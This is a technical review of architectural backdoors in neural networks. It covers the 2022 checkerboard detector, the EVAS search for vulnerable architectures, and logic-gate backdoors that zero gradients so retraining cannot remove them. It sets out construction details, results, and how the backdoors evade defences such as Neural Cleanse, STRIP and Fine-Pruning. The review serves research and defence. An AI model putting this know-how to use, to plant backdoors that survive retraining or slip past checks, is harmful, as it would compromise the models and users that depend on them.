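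The detector still produced a small output on ordinary pictures. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares four of its five authors with the original work, explains that the network learned during training to allow for the average of this output. The detector therefore had to be in place before training. Adding it to a finished network lowered clean accuracy, because the existing weights did not allow for its output. The follow-up also reports that the original backdoor activated only some of the time and that training could disable it. The design also relied on operations that ONNX, a widely used format for storing computation graphs, did not support, so a user who converted the model to ONNX would have run into them. This weakens the claim that the attack needs only common components.

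### Direct use

The researchers compared their backdoor with two attacks that put the backdoor in the weights, BadNets and the "handcrafted" attack of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in which the attacker directly edits the weights of a trained network. On CIFAR-10, the network with the architectural backdoor scored 80.2% on clean pictures and 10.0% on pictures with the checkerboard, while a network without a backdoor scored 81.4% and 77.8%. BadNets did about as well as the architectural attack, and the handcrafted attack was weaker, at 77.0% and 19.6%.

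These figures come from the best of 50 trainings for each attack. Among the networks that scored at least 75% on clean pictures, Bober-Irizar and colleagues kept the one with the highest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy. This is a fair test of direct use, because an attacker who delivers a finished model can train 50 and send the best. But it doesn't show how a typical run performs, and an attacker whose victim retrains the network can't pick the best run. There is also some doubt about which network produced the figures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report using VGG-11, a larger classifier than the AlexNet they use to explain the attack, for all their main experiments, but Langford and colleagues reprint the same figures under AlexNet.

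### Fine-tuning on traffic signs

In the second situation, the attacker trained a classifier on 19,829 pictures of German traffic signs in ten classes. The user then fine-tuned it on 3,158 pictures of Belgian signs in ten roughly matching classes. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and the BadNets backdoor faded more slowly. The architectural backdoor remained after 20 epochs.

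Its triggered accuracy did jump occasionally. The researchers explain that the backdoored network gave the same answer to every triggered picture, but that this answer changed as fine-tuning continued. This is expected from the formula with W·v, since fine-tuning changes W and can give a different class the highest score. The attacker could therefore count on a wrong answer for most signs, but could not control which one. The epoch-by-epoch curves show a single network for each attack. Another comparison in the appendix, limited to backdoored models that an attacker might plausibly have published, gave the same result.

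### Retraining on faces

The most important experiment gave the user a new task as well as new weights. The attacker trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three backdoors. The user then redrew all the weights and trained the network to recognise twelve celebrities in pictures from IMDB-Wiki, a collection of faces. (The CVPR version puts the triggered accuracy of the attacker's models at over 90% before the handover, which would mean that none of the backdoors worked. The preprint has "backdoor success rate" in the same sentence, and this must be what the researchers meant.)

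Retraining removed the handcrafted backdoor as completely as it removed BadNets, but the checkerboard still reduced the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor to chance. In the researchers' example, that network identified four different faces as Will Smith, each with 100% confidence. This particular set of trained weights happened to produce that label, and nobody had chosen it as the target.

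The backdoor made the network perform worse on clean pictures, though the researchers call the loss modest. The backdoored network still named the same four faces correctly without the checkerboard, but its confidence was 37% on one face, compared with 91% for the network without a backdoor, and 80% on another, compared with 100%. Four faces are too few to measure the loss, but they show that the two networks behaved differently on clean pictures.

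The researchers give two figures for how far accuracy fell on this task. The account of the experiment and the supplement both give an eightfold drop, but a comparison across several data sets gives a tenfold drop for the same faces. The researchers do not explain the difference, though the eightfold figure has better support. The ratio may also vary between runs. A network that gives every triggered picture the same name is right only on pictures of that person, so if some of the twelve people have more pictures than others, its triggered accuracy depends on which name it gives.

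To test whether the backdoor survives retraining, the researchers trained each model 50 times and reported the middle half of the results, whereas the CIFAR-10 comparison had kept only the best. They also applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. Of the three attacks, only the architectural one produced drops in accuracy that differed significantly from those of networks without a backdoor. The backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs. All of these tests used small pictures and at most twelve classes.

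### What a working backdoor needs

From these experiments Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded that the detector needs a path from the input to the output. In the preprint they required that this path contain no adjustable weights that could negate the trigger, but their own design breaks this rule, because the signal passes through the fully connected layers before reaching the output. The CVPR version relaxes the requirement. A path without adjustable weights is ideal, but the signal may pass through trained layers if the detector rarely fires during training. The researchers also note in the preprint that small triggers are more likely to occur by chance, so an attacker who wants an inconspicuous pattern has to accept a greater risk that training will cancel the backdoor. They advise defenders to look for the extra path.

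The detector must also work whatever the weights are, because the user may reinitialize them. This design therefore relies on fixed functions that grow very quickly. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use small networks of the kind Gaier and Ha studied as logic gates and combine them into detectors for other patterns, but they did not build any.

The third requirement applies only to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. In an ordinary classifier, the output units are interchangeable before training. Swapping two of them, along with their weights, gives an equally likely initial network with the two classes exchanged. A disturbance further back in the network can't favour one class over another, because the architecture treats them all alike. The attacker therefore has to make the output layer asymmetric.

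The researchers wrote in the preprint that their design could not support targeted attacks. For the CVPR version, they ran an extra experiment in which they added the detector's signal to a single output unit of their choice. After being retrained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the network assigned every triggered image to the chosen class, whichever class it was, possibly because the signal no longer passes through any trained layer before the output. But the user decides which label belongs to which output unit, so the attacker would have to guess that order or rely on a standard one. An output layer with one unusual connection is also much easier to spot, so the researchers concentrated on the untargeted version.

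### How far "inductive bias" describes it

Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe their backdoors as hidden "in the inductive bias of the functions used to train". This is correct in Mitchell's broad sense of the term, because the architecture largely determines how the network treats a picture with a checkerboard, which clean data leave unspecified. Langford and colleagues also use a broad definition, under which an architectural backdoor may bias the network "implicitly or explicitly".

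The phrase can mislead, however. The preferences for slowly varying functions, simple functions and certain directions all affect what a network learns from its data, but the checkerboard detector adds no such preference. It gives the same output for a given picture before and after training, and the closer it comes to the ideal, the less it affects training. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a few months after the preprint, describes the method more plainly as the manual design of trigger detectors. It wrongly adds that the attacker must activate these detectors with poisoned training data, because the users in the retraining experiments trained only on clean data.

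Only part of this backdoor is hard-wired. The detector and the value it adds to the inner layer don't depend on the weights, but the network's final answer does. Some settings of the later weights would stop the added value from affecting that answer, and nobody has proved that training won't find them. The 50 training runs suggest this is unlikely on the data sets the researchers used. Langford and colleagues therefore call the original backdoor's survival probabilistic.

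The same division explains why *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a later survey, describes such a backdoor as re-emerging once retraining converges. New weights leave the fixed routes through the network unchanged, so the detector is present throughout. But an untrained network guesses at chance level with or without the checkerboard, so the trigger can't lower its accuracy until the network has learned its task.

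Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for a backdoored architecture, without designing a detector. But the trigger's effect was too small to matter and disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

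## 2022–2023: searching for architectures with a built-in weakness

The checkerboard backdoor depends on a hand-built detector, which a careful user can find. An attacker would prefer an architecture made only of ordinary layers that is still vulnerable after clean training. In 2022 nobody knew how to design one, but two groups looked for one with neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program tries many architectures and keeps those that score well on a chosen measure. Developers usually choose accuracy as the measure, but these groups chose sensitivity to a trigger.

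### A search that found very little

Bober-Irizar and colleagues modified DARTS, a search method that uses gradient descent to choose the architecture. DARTS puts several candidate operations on each connection, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a plain copy, and mixes their outputs in adjustable proportions. It alternates between training the weights on one set of images and adjusting the proportions to lower the loss on a separate validation set. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest proportions.

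The researchers added a term that rewarded damage from the trigger. If L(val) is the loss on the validation pictures and L(trig) is the loss on the same pictures with the trigger added, the search tried to lower

L(val) − L(trig)

This backdoor loss is zero when the trigger has no effect and negative when the trigger makes the network worse. (The paper's formula reverses the two terms, which contradicts the description beside it.) The researchers first tried maximising L(trig) alone, but that produced a high loss on every picture. The weights were trained only on the task, so any effect of the trigger had to come from the choice of architecture.

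On MNIST, the backdoor loss became negative, but only by a few hundredths. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A difference of 0.03 means the trigger typically multiplies p by about 0.97, lowering it from 95% to 92%, for example. A drop that small rarely changes a prediction, and triggered accuracy did not fall significantly. A few epochs of fine-tuning then removed the effect.

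The only triggers that survived fine-tuning lay outside the range of the data, such as negative pixel values where every real pixel is positive. This resembles the model with two weights, in which training on clean examples never corrected the response to an input missing from those examples. Such triggers are of little use to an attacker, because a program that checks the range of its inputs would reject them.

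Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the search space, because they believe a backdoored architecture needs more complex connections than DARTS can build. Their detector supports this, since it relies on steeply growing functions and a multiplication that the usual DARTS operations don't include. They expect richer spaces, such as networks with random wiring, to contain better backdoors, but they did not search one.

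### Fitting the trigger to the network

Pang, Li and colleagues presented a different method, EVAS (short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search"), in *The Dark Side of AutoML*, the version of their 2022 preprint that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. EVAS makes the problem easier by not requiring a fixed trigger. It also uses an even smaller set of operations than DARTS usually does.

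The group had reason to suspect searched architectures. In 2022, Pang, Xi and colleagues had studied ten popular NAS methods in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* and found that the resulting models tended to be more vulnerable to several kinds of attack than models designed by hand. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* connects this finding with the shallow, wide shapes and many skip connections (direct copies from one layer to a later one) that such searches often produce. Any weakness was a side effect of searching for good performance, whereas EVAS searches for vulnerable architectures on purpose.

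In the scenario for EVAS, the attacker publishes an architecture and the user trains it from scratch on clean data. Pang and colleagues argue that users will accept such an architecture because running their own search is expensive. The attacker then needs a trigger that works on the user's network, and this comes from a second network, the trigger generator. For each picture x, the generator produces a mask m and a pattern p, and combines them pixel by pixel:

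x̃ = x·(1 − m) + p·m

The pattern replaces the picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. Every picture therefore gets its own trigger. Training adjusts the generator until the classifier assigns the altered pictures to the attacker's target class.

An architecture counts as exploitable if some generator achieves this while the classifier remains accurate on clean pictures. Testing this directly would require training a classifier and then a generator for every candidate. EVAS instead scores each candidate using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how quickly gradient descent corrects different patterns of error. Pang and colleagues calculate the kernel for the generator's weights, drawing the classifier's weights at random and averaging the results over many inputs and draws. They then calculate the kernel's condition number, κ, which is its largest eigenvalue divided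 by its smallest.

A low κ means the generator can learn all patterns at similar speeds. Each step multiplies an error pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. If η is 1/λ(max), one step removes the fastest pattern and leaves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the slowest. After ten steps, about 6% of the slowest pattern remains if κ is 4, compared with 60% if κ is 20. EVAS therefore looks for architectures with a low κ, on the assumption that a generator that learns easily against a random classifier will also succeed against a trained one.

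The search covers small modules with four points joined by six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: nothing, a plain copy, a one-by-one convolution, a three-by-three convolution, or average pooling. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. The search starts with a pool of 50 random architectures. At each of 4,000 steps, it samples ten from the pool, takes the one with the lowest score, changes one of its operations at random, and replaces the oldest member of the pool with the result. It never trains a classifier, and it computes at most 4,050 scores, about a quarter of what scoring every architecture would require.

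### What the chosen architecture did

Pang and colleagues compared one architecture that EVAS found on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and two random architectures from the same search space. For each one, they trained a classifier on clean data, fitted a generator to that classifier, and measured the attack success rate. They then kept the generator fixed while the user fine-tuned the classifier or retrained it from scratch. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, and ran only the first step, before any fine-tuning or retraining, on ImageNet16, which has 120 classes of very small images.

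| Attack success rate | EVAS | ResNet-18 | Random I | Random II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original model | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 74.4% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 64.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original model | 61.0% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 50.4% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 49.5% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
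| ImageNet16, original model | 55.8% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 32.2% |

The EVAS architecture has the highest rate in every row. Its lead over ResNet-18 is largest after retraining on CIFAR-10, at 33 percentage points, and smallest after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, at three. Only the retraining rows match the scenario in which the user takes just the architecture. In the other rows, the user runs or fine-tunes a network that the attacker trained.

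The architecture was also less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images, scoring 94.3% against 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% against 78.1% on CIFAR-100. A user who compared the two on CIFAR-100 would have little reason to choose the vulnerable one.

In a further test, the attacker could add triggered pictures to the user's fine-tuning data. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the success rate rose to about 100% and clean accuracy hardly changed. That would be five pictures if the user fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Pang and colleagues conclude that poisoning can greatly strengthen an architectural backdoor. But poisoned examples also change the weights, adding a BadNets-style backdoor. Because the paper gives no comparable results for ResNet-18, the experiment doesn't show how much the architecture contributes.

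### A backdoor or an ordinary weakness?

ResNet-18 has no backdoor in these experiments, but the generator still made it assign 59.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the target class. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. Attackers can make these even for networks that nobody has tampered with, for example by training a generator against the finished classifier. EVAS uses the same procedure, which raises the question of whether its architecture contains something that should be called a backdoor or is simply easier to attack.

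A linear classifier shows how the two differ. Suppose it chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x. Adding a pattern δ to the picture changes w·x by w·δ. An attacker who sees w first can choose δ = c·w, which changes w·x by c·(w·w). Unless all the weights are zero, a large enough c makes this change as large as the attacker wants. With BadNets or the checkerboard, by contrast, the attacker fixes the pattern first and then makes the network respond to it.

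A trigger can also survive retraining without being built into the architecture. Let w′ be the weights after retraining. The old pattern c·w now changes the result by c·(w·w′), which is still positive if w and w′ point in roughly the same direction. They probably do if both were trained on the same data, because both have learned the same features. In the EVAS experiment, the user retrained on the same data set. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had used a harder test, in which the user moved from CIFAR-10 to faces and the trigger stayed the same.

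Results from the control architectures support this explanation. After retraining on CIFAR-10, the old generator kept 79% of its original success rate on the EVAS architecture, 52% on ResNet-18, and 75% and 96% on the two random architectures. On CIFAR-100, it kept 81% on the EVAS architecture and 83–84% on each of the other three. The EVAS architecture started with a higher success rate than the others but lost a similar share of it. These figures therefore show no consistent advantage for EVAS, although Pang and colleagues suggest that its backdoor is inherently less sensitive to retraining.

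A more direct test would be to apply the generator fitted to the EVAS network to a ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures. If it worked equally well there, the trigger would depend on the data, not the architecture. Pang and colleagues do not report this test. They also do not state a limit on how much of a picture a trigger may change. Their objective has no penalty for large masks, and their listed settings include no maximum, although the code they released may impose one. Without a limit, a generator could replace the whole picture with one from the target class, and an accurate classifier would then correctly predict that class.

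Pang and colleagues chose input-specific triggers partly because a generator can model complex patterns, which makes the attack more feasible without a detector in the architecture. That is a reason to credit the generator, which has its own trained weights and takes over much of the role that the hand-built detector played inside the network. In the checkerboard attack, the attacker keeps the pattern secret, but with EVAS, anyone who has the trained model, or trains a similar one, can fit a new generator and attack the model.

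The results against defences fit either interpretation. Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for one small pattern that makes a network assign many pictures to the same class, found nothing suspicious in the EVAS networks, but a network without any backdoor would pass this test too. STRIP, which mixes each input with another and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable, did no better than chance at spotting triggered pictures. An appendix added after the preprint reports the same outcome for ResNet-18 and both random architectures, and attributes the evasion mainly to the input-specific triggers.

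A third defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active and then fine-tunes the rest. Pang and colleagues write that it affected EVAS less than ResNet-18, but their results varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fell by 6 points for EVAS and 15 for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, both fell by about 9 points. On ImageNet16, the rate fell by 23 points for EVAS and 15 for ResNet-18.

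More recent work also suggests that ordinary training leaves such weaknesses in networks generally. A classifier has to separate its classes along some directions in its inner layers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) found such a direction between two classes in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and optimised a trigger to push pictures along it. They conclude that attackers can find such directions in any trained network and do not need to plant them. Their attack also edits the weights to amplify the chosen direction, so it does not show how vulnerable the unedited networks were. But it worked on two very different architectures, neither of them selected for weakness.

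"Susceptible architecture" therefore describes what EVAS found more accurately than "architecture with a backdoor". Such an architecture is still a security problem because it makes its users' models easier to attack, and it is hard to notice because it contains no suspicious part. In the terms used for the small models, it would be a learned tendency towards a general weakness, not towards a response the attacker chose in advance.

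### One architecture among its neighbours

Even that claim holds only if the weakness comes from the architecture and not from one particular set of trained weights. Pang and colleagues tested this by varying their chosen architecture. Five of its six connections carry convolutions, each with a window of either 1×1 or 3×3 pixels. They measured the attack's success rate on all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of the two sizes, and it ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%.

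The two highest values were 87.1% and 79.7%, and the other 30 were all below 70%. The median was 58.0%, slightly below the 59.7% that the same attack achieved on ResNet-18, a standard design. Of the 32 variants, which all closely resemble the chosen architecture, 19 were less vulnerable than ResNet-18. The evidence for a special weakness therefore comes from one or two exceptions.

The chosen architecture must be one of the 32, but none of them has the 81.5% result from the main experiment. The variant with 87.1% is the only one with exactly the same clean accuracy as the chosen architecture, 94.26%. It is almost certainly the same architecture, and perhaps even the same trained classifier with a newly fitted generator. If so, repeating the attack changed the result by 5.5 points, which is more than the 5.1-point lead over ResNet-18 after retraining on CIFAR-100.

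This gives a rough idea of the noise. The 30 variants below 70% have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which run-to-run differences of the size just described could fully explain. Those differences could not easily explain 81.5% and 87.1%, which are well above the rest. The high value on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably not due to a lucky run of the generator, but it could still come from one unusual set of classifier weights, since both measurements may have used the same classifier.

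The other two data sets offer a partial check, because each required a new classifier and a new generator. The architecture again came first on both, leading ResNet-18 by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on ImageNet16, compared with 22 on CIFAR-10. Coming first on all three data sets is some evidence that the property is stable, but its size is much less certain.

Repeated runs would settle this, but Pang and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of runs. They mention retraining with different random seeds but give only one percentage for each case. Matching the 50 runs behind the checkerboard results would require training the chosen architecture many times on clean data, fitting a new generator to each network, and doing the same for ResNet-18 and several neighbouring architectures.

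The search algorithm uses only the scores, not attack success rates, so it can't favour an architecture because of a lucky attack. However, Pang and colleagues describe their architecture as a sample of what EVAS found. They do not report how many searches they ran, how they chose the sample, or how vulnerable the results of other searches were, so readers can't tell what the method usually finds.

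### Does the score predict the weakness?

To check their score, Pang and colleagues trained 900 random architectures, fitted a generator to each and compared the attack success rates with the scores. They report that lower scores correlated strongly with higher success, but they give no coefficient. The ordinary kernel score of the classifier itself, which other researchers use to predict accuracy, correlated very weakly with attack success (a Kendall coefficient of 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). This comparison supports calculating the kernel for the generator.

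The same coefficient can be calculated for a smaller set of architectures. Pang and colleagues changed the operations on two connections of the chosen architecture in all 25 possible ways and published the score and success rate of each version. In 205 of the 300 pairs of versions, the one with the lower score had the higher success rate, which gives a coefficient of −0.37. Chance alone would produce about 150 such pairs.

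The score is therefore only a loose guide to vulnerability in this range. The chosen architecture has both the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest attack success rate. But the version with the next lowest score, 3.68, had a success rate of only 46.8%, while three versions with scores near 20 had rates between 50% and 53%. An attacker who relied on the score alone could easily have chosen an architecture less vulnerable than ResNet-18.

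Among the sampled architectures, the less accurate ones also tended to be easier to attack, with a coefficient of −0.39. Pang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because a backdoored model has to learn one function for clean pictures and another for triggered ones. That reasoning applies to data poisoning, but the classifier in this experiment was trained only on clean pictures and had one function to learn. It may simply be easier to push an input from one class to another when the classifier separates its classes poorly.

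### An unconfirmed shortcut

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of small and large convolutions create "shortcuts" in the architecture that recognise the trigger patterns, but they leave the causes to future work. The variants show that the mix of window sizes may matter, but not why. If a shortcut exists, researchers should be able to find it by tracing the trigger's signal through the connections, then remove it and see whether the attack fails. Neither version of the paper describes such an experiment.

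The published version compares heatmaps of the regions that influence each network's decision, using 100 clean pictures. The EVAS network's maps overlapped with those of the two random architectures by about 60%, and the two random architectures' maps overlapped with each other by 64%. The researchers found no significant difference between the vulnerable architecture and the less vulnerable ones. This doesn't rule out a shortcut that only triggered pictures activate, but it isn't evidence for one.

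EVAS's code is public, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a later attack that searches for weak architectures in the same way. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* nevertheless treats architecture search as an established route for backdoors and describes the resulting architectures as malicious even when users train them on clean data. The published measurements are too few to support that description.

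Later attacks have mostly returned to constructing the backdoor directly. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) mentions NAS as one way for a tampered model to reach a user, but its attacker modifies the architecture directly. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), the backdoor is logic in the model's code that a trigger activates. The theoretical construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses no search. It applies to a specific class of networks, in which the first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.

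## 2024: arbitrary triggers and the claim that no training removes them

The 2022 backdoor recognised only a checkerboard, and training could sometimes disable it. In a February 2024 preprint, Langford and colleagues describe a detector for any pattern the attacker chooses, and argue that no amount of training can remove the resulting backdoor. Later papers often cite the work as Langford and colleagues (2025) because it appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

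The attacker again controls only the model definition, but this user is more careful. The user checks the definition for obvious tampering, such as a condition that tests for one particular input. They then run the model in an isolated environment, train it on their own data and check its accuracy. Finally, they convert it to a computation graph in a format such as ONNX, so the backdoor must consist of operations that the format supports. The original checkerboard detector did not meet this requirement.

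### Recognising any pattern without weights

A logic gate takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. Langford and colleagues built gates from standard components that have no weights, so training can't change them. Their basic gate is NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. For inputs a and b, the sum (1 − a) + (1 − b) is 0 if both are 1 and positive otherwise, so applying a fixed step function that turns every positive number into 1 gives NAND.

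Every other gate can be built from NAND. NOT a is NAND(a, a), a AND b is the NOT of NAND(a, b), and a OR b is NAND(NOT a, NOT b). Together these gates can compute any function from n bits to one bit. The construction uses an AND for each combination of bits that should give 1, then joins the results with OR. There may be up to 2ⁿ such combinations, but a detector for one exact pattern needs only one of them, so it grows only in proportion to the size of the pattern. If white pixels are 1 and black pixels are 0, a three-by-three checkerboard with five white pixels takes four NOTs and eight ANDs. Real pixels take many values, but fixed thresholds can turn them into bits. With eight bits for each of three colours, nine pixels make 216 bits, which takes 215 ANDs.

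Unlike the 2022 detector, gates can check individual pixels at fixed positions, so they output 0 for a sharp edge and 1 for the checkerboard. But they also output 0 for a checkerboard shifted by one pixel, unless the attacker adds gates for the other positions. The attacker still needs a pattern that is rare in clean pictures.

Many combinations of operations can produce the same gate. Langford and colleagues listed the output NAND should return for each pair of inputs, then tried random combinations of operations that have no weights. Using four operations, they found 1,067 exact versions and 7,709 with a small error. They call a detector "faint" if its output is close to the intended values but not exact. An attacker can sharpen a faint detector by rescaling its output and raising it to a power. Raising to the fourth power, for example, reduces 0.1 to 0.0001 and leaves 1 unchanged.

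### Twelve types

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and how the network uses it. A constant-based detector stores fixed numbers in the computation graph and compares the input with them. An operator-based detector stores no numbers, so the pattern it recognises depends only on which operations it applies to which parts of the input.

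The signal can take one of three routes. A separate path, as in the 2022 design, carries it around the network's own layers, so nothing disturbs it. A shared path carries it through those layers together with the image data. The attacker then has to leave ordinary data intact when the trigger is absent, and a targeted attack needs a signal that later layers will treat as the chosen class. An interleaved path runs through some layers and around others. It needs several partial detectors that together recognise the trigger, which makes it hard to build and, the researchers expect, very hard to find.

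The attack can be targeted or untargeted, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 types. Langford and colleagues write that every architectural backdoor fits this scheme. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues credit them with the first method for arbitrary triggers but report that their own backdoors for language models fall outside the scheme.

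### Results on CIFAR-10

Langford and colleagues built a backdoor of each type and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, mainly using ResNet-18. All twelve had an attack success rate of 100% and caused no loss of clean accuracy. Most slowed the network only slightly:

| Path and goal | Operator-based: extra running time | Constant-based: extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% |
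| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Shared, targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% |

The researchers give the median as 5.4%, the lower of the two middle values. The usual median, halfway between them, is 5.7%. The slowest type took about 115 times as long as the original network and needed an exceptional amount of memory, so any user would notice it. For half of the types, the backdoor added fewer than ten lines to a minimal model definition.

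In a separate test, Langford and colleagues repeated the 2022 comparison on AlexNet, again keeping the best of 50 networks. A network with one of their untargeted backdoors scored 81.4% on clean pictures, the same as a network without a backdoor, and 10.0% on pictures containing the trigger. The 2022 backdoor had lowered clean accuracy to 80.2%.

At a triggered accuracy of 10.0%, a tenth of the triggered pictures still received the correct label. If the untargeted backdoors in the table behaved similarly, their success rate of 100% is probably the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor took effect, since it can't be the share that were misclassified.

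All of these experiments used the checkerboard, to allow comparison with the earlier work. The claim that the method works for any pattern therefore rests on the argument about logic gates, not on measurements with other triggers. That argument is sound for exact patterns of bits, but it doesn't show how well such detectors recognise a pattern photographed from an angle or in poor light.

The backdoor doesn't have to be in place before training. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into architectures with a backdoor. Accuracy did not fall when the detector was perfect. They then tested three types of backdoor with imperfect detectors, at average errors of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original in eight of the nine cases. It fell to 90.76% in the ninth, a targeted backdoor on a shared path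 with a detector error of 0.1.

### Why training cannot remove it

Let f(x) be the list of class scores that the ordinary network gives for a picture x, and let d(x) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The network with the backdoor computes

f\*(x) = f(x)·(1 − d(x))

f\*(x) equals f(x) unless the trigger is present, in which case every score is 0, whatever weights f contains. In the 2022 design, training could in principle find weights that cancelled the detector's signal, but no such weights exist in this one.

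Training on triggered pictures with correct labels doesn't help either. If L is the loss and w is any weight in f, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (1 − d(x))·(∂L/∂f\*)·(∂f/∂w)

On a triggered picture the first factor is 0, so the gradient is 0 and the picture has no effect on the weights. In the model with two weights and a fixed connection, a single correct example of the trigger was enough to move w2 to −5 and cancel the backdoor. Change that model to

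ŷ = (w1·x1 + w2·x2)·(1 − d)

where d is 1 on the trigger, and suppose the user adds the example (0, 1) with the label 7. The output there is 0 and the loss is ½·7² = 24.5. It remains 24.5 however long training continues, because neither weight receives a gradient from this example.

When all ten scores are 0, a classifier that converts scores into probabilities gives each class 10%. The checkerboard backdoor of 2022, by contrast, could make a network fully confident in a wrong answer. A targeted attack can add a fixed list of scores c that applies only under the trigger:

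f\*(x) = f(x)·(1 − d(x)) + c·d(x)

The network then outputs c on triggered pictures whatever its weights are, although the attacker still has to know which output unit stands for which label.

The guarantee is weaker if the backdoor zeroes an inner layer's output instead of the final scores. Later layers then receive the same zeros for every triggered picture, so they give the same answer each time, provided no other connection carries information past the zeroed layer. Training can change that answer but can't make it depend on the picture.

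Accidental firing, which helped training cancel the backdoor in 2022, here causes a loss of accuracy that no training can recover. Suppose a ten-class network is right on 93% of clean pictures and its detector fires by mistake on 1% of them. On that 1% the network can only guess, so its overall accuracy is about 0.99 × 93% + 0.01 × 10% = 92.2%.

To make the detector almost exact, Langford and colleagues start from one that gives the same value v on every triggered picture. Their formula for sharpening it amounts to

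d\*(x) = (1 − |d(x) − v|)^α

which is 1 when d(x) = v and close to 0 elsewhere if α is large. However, this works only if d(x) always stays less than 2 away from v. If the difference were 3, the formula would give (−2)^α, which is enormous. The researchers don't state this limit, but a detector made of exact logic gates respects it, since its output is always 0 or 1.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues had already used zero gradients to make a backdoor persist. They combined three copies of a network and let the majority decide the output. Changing a single weight can affect only one copy, so it never changes the majority. The gradient for every weight is therefore zero on every input, and fine-tuning leaves the network unchanged. This protects any backdoor in the weights against gradient descent, but not against a user who discards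 the weights. Such a network would also learn nothing if trained from scratch. In Langford and colleagues' construction, only triggered pictures have a zero gradient, so the network can learn its ordinary task from new weights.

### What the guarantee requires

The detector has to read a representation that the attacker can interpret without knowing the trained weights, which Langford and colleagues call "semantically meaningful". The input picture qualifies, and so does the output of an earlier network with frozen weights. If the user later trains those weights, the network's outputs change meaning and the detector may no longer recognise the trigger.

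The researchers also count the network's final output as meaningful, and they built a backdoor that reads only that output. It responds when a picture has features common to three particular classes. The output comes to represent classes only through training, so the backdoor's response to a given picture depends on the network's weights. The backdoor can reappear after retraining if the user teaches the network the same classes in the same order.

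Later designs for language models depend on trained weights in other ways. Küchler and colleagues' backdoor compares values inside the model with a number they obtained by running the trained model on the trigger, so new weights would require a new number. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, the detector reads the input tokens directly, but the backdoor then shifts an internal representation in a direction that retraining could make meaningless.

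The backdoor also depends on the user leaving the architecture and its inputs unchanged. Many users replace a network's last layer for a new task. If the new layer takes its input from a point before the backdoor acts, the backdoor no longer affects the result. Langford and colleagues propose a defence that adds a trainable layer in front of the network, which can alter the trigger before it reaches the detector. Resizing or compressing a picture can also alter a trigger that is an exact pattern of pixels.

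This weakens the attack's motivating example, in which a driver wants to avoid a camera on a private road and the architecture contains a detector for a sticker beside the number plate. The sticker would appear at a different size, angle and brightness in every picture. A detector made of gates could accept many variants, but each would make it larger and more likely to fire by accident. The proof assumes this problem is solved, because it starts from a detector that outputs the value v on every triggered input.

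### Does a hard-wired response count as inductive bias?

Langford and colleagues checked whether their backdoors affected training by training networks with and without a backdoor from the same random seed, with every source of chance variation disabled. The resulting weights were identical bit for bit. This is expected from the formula if the detector is perfect, because the factor 1 − d(x) is then exactly 1 on clean pictures, so every prediction, loss and gradient is the same at every step.

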